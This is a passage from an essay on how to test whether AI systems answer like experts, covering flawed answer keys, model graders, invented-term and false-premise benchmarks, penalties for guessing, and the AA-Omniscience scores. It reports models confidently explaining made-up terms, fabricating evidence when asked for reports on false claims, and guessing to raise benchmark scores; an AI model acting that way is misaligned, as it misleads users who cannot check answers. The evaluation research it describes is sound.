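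They also conjecture that, in principle, someone who has only learned to talk about a practice can become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They began testing people who had been blind from an early age, hoping to find where the conjecture fails, and were surprised to find no limit. If the conjecture is right, a conversation can never show that someone can build a detector. The game can still be used to test the expert claim, which is only about answering questions.

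A more serious problem is that a pretender can seem to belong to a field without being right. It can pass by repeating a mistake that everyone in the field makes, and a system that knew better than the physicists might fail because it didn't repeat the mistake. Banning mathematics would also leave much of what physicists know untested.

The imitation games that researchers have played with language models mostly test whether a model can pass for a person. *Who are you?* reports that Jones and Bergen found interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games when it was told to adopt a persona. The older GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games with their best instructions, compared with 66% for real people. Passing for a person is a much lower standard than passing for a physicist, since most people couldn't answer a physicist's questions either.

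*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) comes closer to Collins's design because the judge is an insider. One language model tries to pass as another type of model, and a model of that type is the judge. The impostor may first interview another copy of the judge's model for any length of time, much as Collins spent years with the physicists. But it is imitating a type of model rather than a member of a profession. To test the expert claim, specialists would have to question a hidden colleague and a hidden system about their subject, and other specialists would have to check which answers were true.

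### When the answer key is wrong

Most benchmarks avoid live judges by having specialists write the answers in advance, so the scores are reliable only if the specialists are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers didn't have to check an answer fully if that would have taken more than about five minutes. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Humanity's Last Exam* that other experts who later reviewed the public questions disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of them. The estimate was about 18% for a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The estimated disagreement also depended on how many people reviewed each question, and rose to 25% with a single reviewer.

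The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published literature. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. This doesn't contradict the 18%, because the two checks used different subjects and standards, and an answer can be misleading without being false. Some disagreements may also come from reviewers' mistakes.

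*HLE-Verified*, a corrected version of the exam, gives a third estimate. Its team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs changed only the accompanying explanation, not the answer. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% on these questions and from 33% to 43% on the whole set. Since a 38-point gain on these questions produced a 10-point gain overall, they must make up about a quarter of the total.

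In one of the medical questions, a patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key wrongly listed the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The correct answer was the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

Errors of this kind put a ceiling on the score of a system that is always right. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a system's score is

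(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *w*

where *a* is its accuracy on questions with a correct key and *w* is how often it happens to give the same wrong answer as a faulty key. For a perfect system, *a* is 1 and *w* is 0, so the score is 1 − *e*. If every disputed key on Humanity's Last Exam were wrong, the ceiling would be about 85% for the whole exam, or 71% for chemistry and biology by FutureHouse's figure.

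A score above the ceiling set by errors in the answer key would be suspicious, because a system can only reach it by giving wrong answers that match the key, which it may have memorised. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA implies that either very few of the 198 answers in the key are wrong or the model gives some of the same wrong answers.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose the key is right on 85% of questions, a system is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the key wrong on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of questions, while the key is right and the system wrong on 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the system about 61% of the time, but an examiner who relies on the key marks the system wrong in all of these cases.

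### Letting models correct the key

Examiners who use the better models to find mistakes in an answer key may find only the mistakes that lower those models' scores. Suppose that 100 answers in the key are wrong. On 60 of these questions, all the leading models give the right answer, so the examiners look again and correct the key. On the other 40, the models give the same wrong answer as the key, so nobody notices. The models' score on these 100 questions rises from 40 to 100 after the corrections, although only 60 of their answers are right. In the extreme case, examiners would replace the whole key with the models' majority answers, which would give a perfect score to any model that always agreed with the majority.

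The *HLE-Verified* team took precautions against this. Outside experts and models both screened the questions, and two independent teams of experts proposed repairs. Models attempted each question eight times and suggested some corrections, but people made the final decisions. The team explicitly does not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer is correct. These rules reduce the danger, though an expert who has just read a model's persuasive correction may find it harder to judge the question independently.

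The team also had an interest in the result, because Alibaba develops the Qwen models and included them in the comparison. There is no sign that it favoured them. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole set, about as much as most of the other models, and a competitor's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gained the most, at 11.5 points.

### Models as examiners

Even with a perfect key, a grader has to decide whether "2√3" and "the square root of twelve" are the same answer. On large tests the grader is usually another language model. Its task is much easier than judging an answer without a key, since it only has to recognise that two expressions mean the same thing. Phan and colleagues told their grader not to argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This instruction keeps the grader from replacing a specialist's judgement with its own, but it also means that a correct answer is marked wrong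 when the key is wrong.

A grader without an answer key, such as a model marking an essay or a legal opinion, needs to know the subject, as Plato's examiner did. A model with no more knowledge of the subject than the system it is grading may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Testers can give it a checklist written by specialists, but the checklist then serves as the answer key.

The usual way to check a grader is to have specialists mark a sample of the same answers. How often the two agree can be a misleading measure. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that passes everything will agree with the specialists 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

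κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the grader that passes everything, both kinds of agreement are 90%, so κ is zero.

It is more useful still to measure the two kinds of error separately. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the grader passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. If it passes a share *o* of all answers, the system's true accuracy is

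(*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a grader passes 80% of a system's answers, including 98% of the right ones. If it also passes 10% of the wrong answers (*f* = 10%), the system's accuracy is about 80%. If it passes 40% of them, the accuracy is about 69%. Wrong answers that sound expert are the most likely to pass, so testers should measure *f* on those rather than on obvious blunders. They should also repeat the check for each field and each system, because a grader that is reliable in chemistry may be poor at law, and may be lenient towards a model whose writing resembles its own. Sheppert's warning that results depended on which model did the marking applies here too.

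All these checks need specialists, though far fewer than marking every answer would take. They also depend on the specialists' verdicts being correct, but reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam disagreed with other specialists' answers on about one question in seven.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

For some questions, a judge can confirm an answer without being able to find it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but most can check the answer 83 and 97 by multiplying them. A student who can't work out an integral can often check one by differentiating it, which is more mechanical. In these cases Plato's step 3 is false, or at least the judge needs much less knowledge than the person who answers.

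Proofs in a language such as Lean take this furthest. The checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works. It can do this for 17 million lines that no person will ever read in full. Someone who knows the subject must still check that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far less work than following the proof.

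A judge can also test a general answer on small cases. *HLE-Verified* describes a mathematics question in Humanity's Last Exam whose answer key was a formula, which turned out to be wrong when worked through for small values of *n*. Such a test can refute a formula, but passing it doesn't prove that the formula holds for every *n*. Many easy checks are similarly one-sided. If a system says a number is not prime, it can give two factors greater than 1 for the judge to multiply, but if it says the number is prime, it has to supply a proof.

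Predictions are easy to check once the outcome is known. A system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. Predictions stated as probabilities take longer to judge, because one dry day doesn't refute a 70% chance of rain. Huang's simulation scores each prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome and averages the scores over many rounds. This works for weather and elections, but the outcomes come too late for people who ask about the next century's climate.

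Running a program, repeating a chemical reaction or trying a repair checks an answer in a similar way. As with Levy's brake pads, the check confirms only the observed result. A program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs nobody tried, and a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis.

Other questions have an answer in principle, but no result settles them. Levy's example is how the 2008 recession affected deaths. One study attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to it, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer. Yet there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count, but nobody can count how many people would have died without the recession. The same difficulty arises in asking whether a policy worked, why a war began or whether a preventive treatment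 helped a particular patient.

Ethics, the interpretation of literature and much of history lack even that kind of evidence. Phan and colleagues kept ethical and open-ended questions out of Humanity's Last Exam. The *HLE-Verified* team tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could reliably determine the correct answers. About three quarters of the humanities and social science answers that it hadn't accepted at first remained uncertain. This is partly because of which experts the team had, since most of the physics answers it hadn't accepted at first also remained uncertain.

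In law, only some answers can be checked against an outcome. A court's decision shows whether a system predicted the ruling correctly, but lawyers may argue for decades about whether the ruling was right. On questions like that, a test can measure how often specialists accept the system's answers and one another's, but not how often those answers are true.

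## Knowing when there is no answer to give

A system that never declines to answer can get a perfect score on a test in which every question has an answer. Suppose a system answers 95% of such questions correctly and makes something up whenever a question has no answer. It would score 95% on an ordinary exam, but only about 68% (95% of 72%) on the questions that blind users asked about their photographs, because 28% of those questions had no answer.

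The expert claim requires a system to say when nobody knows the answer, so a test of the claim needs some questions with no known answer. It also needs questions with known answers, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would pass a test without them. Psychologists had the same problem when they tried to measure people's knowledge by asking them what they knew, and they solved it by mixing real items with invented ones.

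### Knowledge and the habit of claiming it

In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked students to rate their familiarity with 150 people, events, books, scientific terms and other items, from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). One item in five was a foil, which the researchers had made up. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) reprints the page on physical sciences, where the foils "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax" appear among real items such as nebula, photon and plate tectonics.

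Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know a foil is a false alarm. When any rating above zero counts as a claim, 137 students averaged a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Two hypothetical students, Ruth and Max, show why a tester needs both rates.

| | Ruth | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Real items claimed | 72 of 120 (60%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Foils claimed | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
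| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 50 points | 20 points |
| Hit rate plus false-alarm rate | 70 points | 140 points |

On a list with no foils, Max would seem to know more. The foils suggest that he says yes to most things. Paulhus and Harms use the difference between the two rates as a simple measure of knowledge and their sum as a measure of the tendency to claim it. They also use a standard measure called *d*′, which assumes that feelings of familiarity follow one bell curve for real items and another for foils. It is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

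*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. Ruth's *d*′ is about 1.5 and Max's is about 0.6.

The two measures seem to capture different things. In the 2003 study, students who were better at telling real items from foils also did better on an intelligence test, while those who claimed to know more items of both kinds scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire. Students claimed to know fewer items when Paulhus and colleagues warned them that some did not exist, though the more narcissistic students still claimed more than the others. In another experiment, students claimed more when the researchers told them to make a good impression, even though all of them knew about the foils. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the instructions, for machines as well as people.

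In five studies with 570 people, Stav Atir and colleagues found that those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, biology, philosophy or literature were more likely to claim familiarity with invented items from that field. Fradera (2015) describes the studies in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*. The invented biology items included "meta-toxin" and "retroplex". The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for people's confidence in their general knowledge. Warning people that some items were fake made everyone more careful, but the self-described experts still made more of these errors.

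Atir and colleagues attribute this to a vague feeling of knowing. Somebody who knows the words "metabolic", "retrograde" and "complex" may find "retroplex" familiar. Confidence can also produce the effect without much knowledge. In the last study, people who had just taken an easy quiz on US geography then claimed to know more places that don't exist. The studies measured how expert people felt, so they do not establish that a real specialist is easier to fool than a beginner. But they are a good reason to give specialists the same foils before judging a machine's results.

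### Invented terms

Language models learn from text about nearly every field, so almost any invented term resembles something in their training. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made foils for models, which are invented terms and names, by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of the names of historical events became "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion words and word fragments and removed every foil that appeared in it, which left 62,411.

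They asked some questions that left open whether the thing existed ("Is there anything called X?") and others that took it for granted ("What does X mean?" or "Where was X discovered?"). A second model judged whether each reply declined to answer. Any reply that did not decline counted as a hallucination. These are some of the rates for invented terms:

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked about a place |
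|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

The first two models nearly always recognised that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but often explained such terms as if they were real when asked what they meant. A tester who asked only whether terms existed would conclude that the models were very reliable. Even that question worked less well for invented names of events, works and places, 29% of which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as real.

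Jung and Gonen also asked about real things, so they could separate knowledge from habit, as Paulhus did. Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models declined most often on invented items, but they also tended to decline more often on common real ones, so part of their good result comes from declining often in general. Specialised training did not reliably help. A medical version of one Google model hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But a legal model hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from.

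Some of the foils have a plausible meaning. In "levamisole dermatitis", for example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A doctor would probably take the phrase to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug, but a model that confidently said so would count as hallucinating. Some of the 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro may be sensible readings of this kind. Replies that decline to answer can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies, and 11 of them contained a false statement about something related.

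Nobody gave these questions to specialists, so the rates do not show whether models are worse than people. The students' 25% is not a fair comparison, because a faint sense of having heard of cholarine is a much smaller error than explaining what it is. The newest commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5, is well behind today's best. Jung and Gonen note that in current products a web search often prevents the error, since it finds nothing about the invented term.

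### False premises and nonsense

A question can also assume something false about real things. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. They turned each claim into five requests that took it for granted to different degrees. As an invented example, take the false claim that garlic cures flu. The mildest request would be "Does garlic cure flu?" and the strongest would be a demand for a report with citations on how garlic cures flu.

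The models they tested were in wide use in December 2025, and all could answer either after long reasoning or with little or none. Reasoning made them 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall. Even so, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report.

The last range probably overstates how often the models would mislead someone who only wanted to know whether a claim was true. A person who demands a report supporting a claim may be preparing for a debate, and a model that writes it may be following instructions. Inventing evidence is harder to excuse. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two of the models supported false claims, and about 12% of them contained fabricated evidence, nearly always when the model had been asked for an article or report.

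The true claims serve as the control. Reasoning raised the model Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered it on true claims from 77% to 70%, so part of the improvement came from the model disagreeing more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, from 72% to 73% on false claims and from 70% to 83% on true ones.

The mixed claims are closer to questions without a definite answer, because the right response is to take neither side. With reasoning on, the models gave a neutral reply only 4% to 18% of the time. Reasoning lowered the rate for several of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell from 19% to 5%. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that training models to reach a single correct answer, which suits mathematics, encourages them to draw confident conclusions when the evidence doesn't support one.

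BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, was used to test somewhat newer models. Arena, a website that compares AI models, reports that models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions, across 88 models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, while the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 48%. More reasoning often didn't help. Larger models tended to do better, but one with 685 billion parameters scored only 13%. These large differences between capable models suggest that developers can train a model to reject nonsense, and that a generally capable model won't necessarily do so.

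The ranking deserves less trust. Three models marked the replies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked first. All 100 questions were nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The test needs an equal number of sensible questions that look just as odd, and physics alone could supply enough of them.

### Why guessing pays

Most examinations give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such marking, however unsure the person or system is. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores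 60, because the second loses no points for its 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that developers train models to do well on such tests, so the models guess when unsure, as if they were always sitting an exam. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

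The arithmetic proves that guessing raises a score, but not that benchmarks are the main reason models guess. Models could also guess because users prefer answers, or because the people who wrote the training text seldom said they didn't know something. The argument is still plausible, because a developer that taught its model to decline to answer would see it fall in most rankings.

Some human exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose that AI benchmarks do the same and state the rule in the instructions. If testers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a chance *p* of being right, the expected score is

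*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but that is the penalty for a threshold of about 67%.

The instructions should state the penalty for a wrong answer because the right level of caution depends on it. Answering only when 90% sure is sensible if a mistake loses 9 points, but too cautious if it loses 1. If the penalty is stated, a single model that adjusts its caution to match could perform best at every confidence threshold.

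### What the theorem on hallucination proves

People sometimes cite *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) as proof that language models will always make things up. Its mathematical result applies only to base models, before any further training, and concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

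The proof generously assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact and no falsehoods. It also assumes that there are far more possible false statements than true ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier than another. Finally, it concerns models that are calibrated in a special sense. If the model produces each statement in a group once in a million times, those statements must also appear in real text once in a million times each, on average. The argument runs roughly as follows.

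1. The training text is a sample, so it misses some facts. Suppose that 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of this figure, by the Good-Turing method.
2. A calibrated model imitates real text, so at least about 20% of the facts it states must also be ones it has not seen.
3. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false.
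4. At least about 20% of its statements of this kind will therefore be false.

The precise version subtracts a few terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. For lunches, where one true combination of food, place and time competes with perhaps a million false ones, the third term is only 0.03%. But a birthday has just 364 false alternatives, which makes the term about 82%, so this version of the theorem proves nothing about birthdays if 20% of them appear once. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues fixes this with a sharper bound, in which the corresponding term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. With 100 million training examples, that bound guarantees an error rate of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

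The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or on facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Models make both kinds of error, but for other reasons. More importantly, a model can avoid the hallucinations the theorem predicts by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can add 3 and 8 and give the chemical symbol for gold, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" much more often than people write it. So even if the training text contains some admissions of ignorance, the model has to make them more often than the text does.

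A system can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, which concerns stated confidence. For example, a model that gives a date with a stated confidence of 1% may be perfectly calibrated. The theorem instead concerns how often a model produces a statement. It therefore explains why developers need a further stage of training to reduce hallucination, but it is no obstacle to the expert claim.

### A score that charges for wrong answers

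AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers. Its original 6,000 questions, from Jackson and colleagues, cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The instructions tell models that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as declined. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined replies, the two main measures are

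net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. In an invented example, two models each get 100 questions and give no partially correct answers.

| | Bold model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 |
| Declined | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 25 | 45 |
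| Hallucination rate | 88% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 37% | 9% |

The bold model has higher accuracy, but the careful one has a much higher net score. A user who can't check the answers would also be better off with the careful model, since fewer than one in ten of its answers are wrong.

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and declined none, would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers were wrong. For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, the share of wrong answers among those given is more useful, and it can be calculated from the other figures.

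A right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, so a model with a chance *p* of being right can expect to gain *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, by answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 50%. At 60% the model gains 0.2 points on average, and at 40% it loses 0.2. A 50% threshold may be suitable for a quiz, but few patients would want a drug dose that had only a 51% chance of being right.

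The penalty for wrong answers can determine which model ranks first. With no penalty, the bold model wins by 60 to 50. The two tie at a penalty of a third of a point, and the careful model wins at any higher penalty. At 9 points, the careful model scores 5 and the bold model scores −255, though this comparison is a little unfair because a model told about such a penalty might decline to answer more often. By their own description, Jackson and colleagues instruct models to be careful but don't specify how careful, an ambiguity that Kalai and colleagues wanted to remove.

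### From 4.8 to 54

When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and, as the two figures imply, about 31% wrongly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

No model came close to doing that. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none answered more than 39% correctly and the instructions favoured declining. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model that got only 16% right, scored higher, about −6, because it declined much more often. This is evidence for Kalai and colleagues'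 view that models had learned to guess, since a sentence of instructions did little to stop most of them.

A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Artificial Analysis' revised version of the test, with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. These scores are not directly comparable with the 4.8, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, so the improvement was probably larger than it looks.

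Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third on net score. The published figures are enough to roughly reconstruct how it and Gemini 4 Carbon answered.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partially right | 10 | 37 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

The second column adds up to 101 because the figures are rounded. Fable closely resembles the bold model, and Gemini the careful one. Fable gave more correct answers, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Gemini's. Gemini is the better source on this kind of question for a user who can't check the answers. A user who can easily check them, or who will look up whatever the model declines to answer, might prefer Fable for its extra correct answers.

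A low hallucination rate alone is a poor guide. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but did not make the top three on net score. Its net score was therefore no higher than 46, so at that hallucination rate it must have answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly.

Models did not become steadily more cautious as scores rose from 4.8 to 54. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in June that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored high because of its accuracy, not because it hallucinated little. Fable 5 also passed 9% of the questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its score is partly that model's. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Developers can raise the net score by adding knowledge or by reducing guesses, and only separate figures for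 accuracy and hallucination show which they did.

The incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests in a widely used general ranking, so false answers lower a model's score in that ranking too. Kalai and colleagues asked for something close to this, though they also wanted penalties in the established tests.

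### Adding questions without answers

Every question in AA-Omniscience is supposed to have exactly one correct answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model recognises that it doesn't know an answer, but not whether it recognises that a question has no answer. A model can have the first ability without the second. For example, it might decline to state the energy content of coal coke because it doesn't know the figure, but still describe who won the Battle for Wagner, even though that question has no answer.

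A test of the expert claim could make 20% of its questions foils, questions with false premises or open problems, the same share that Paulhus used for foils. AA-Omniscience gives no points for declining to answer, which is reasonable when an answer exists. But a specialist who says that the battle in the question never happened, or that nobody has solved the problem, has answered correctly and should get a point. "I don't know" would still earn nothing, because it leaves open whether somebody else knows.

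With these rules, a program that declined every question would still score zero. One that rejected every question as meaningless would earn 20 points per 100 questions and lose 80 on the ordinary ones, for a net score of −60. One that always produced an answer would earn at most 80 points and lose 20 on the foils, so it could not score above 60 even if it knew every fact in the test. Specialists would have to take the same test, with foils from their own fields, since Atir's results suggest that some of them would claim to recognise a few.
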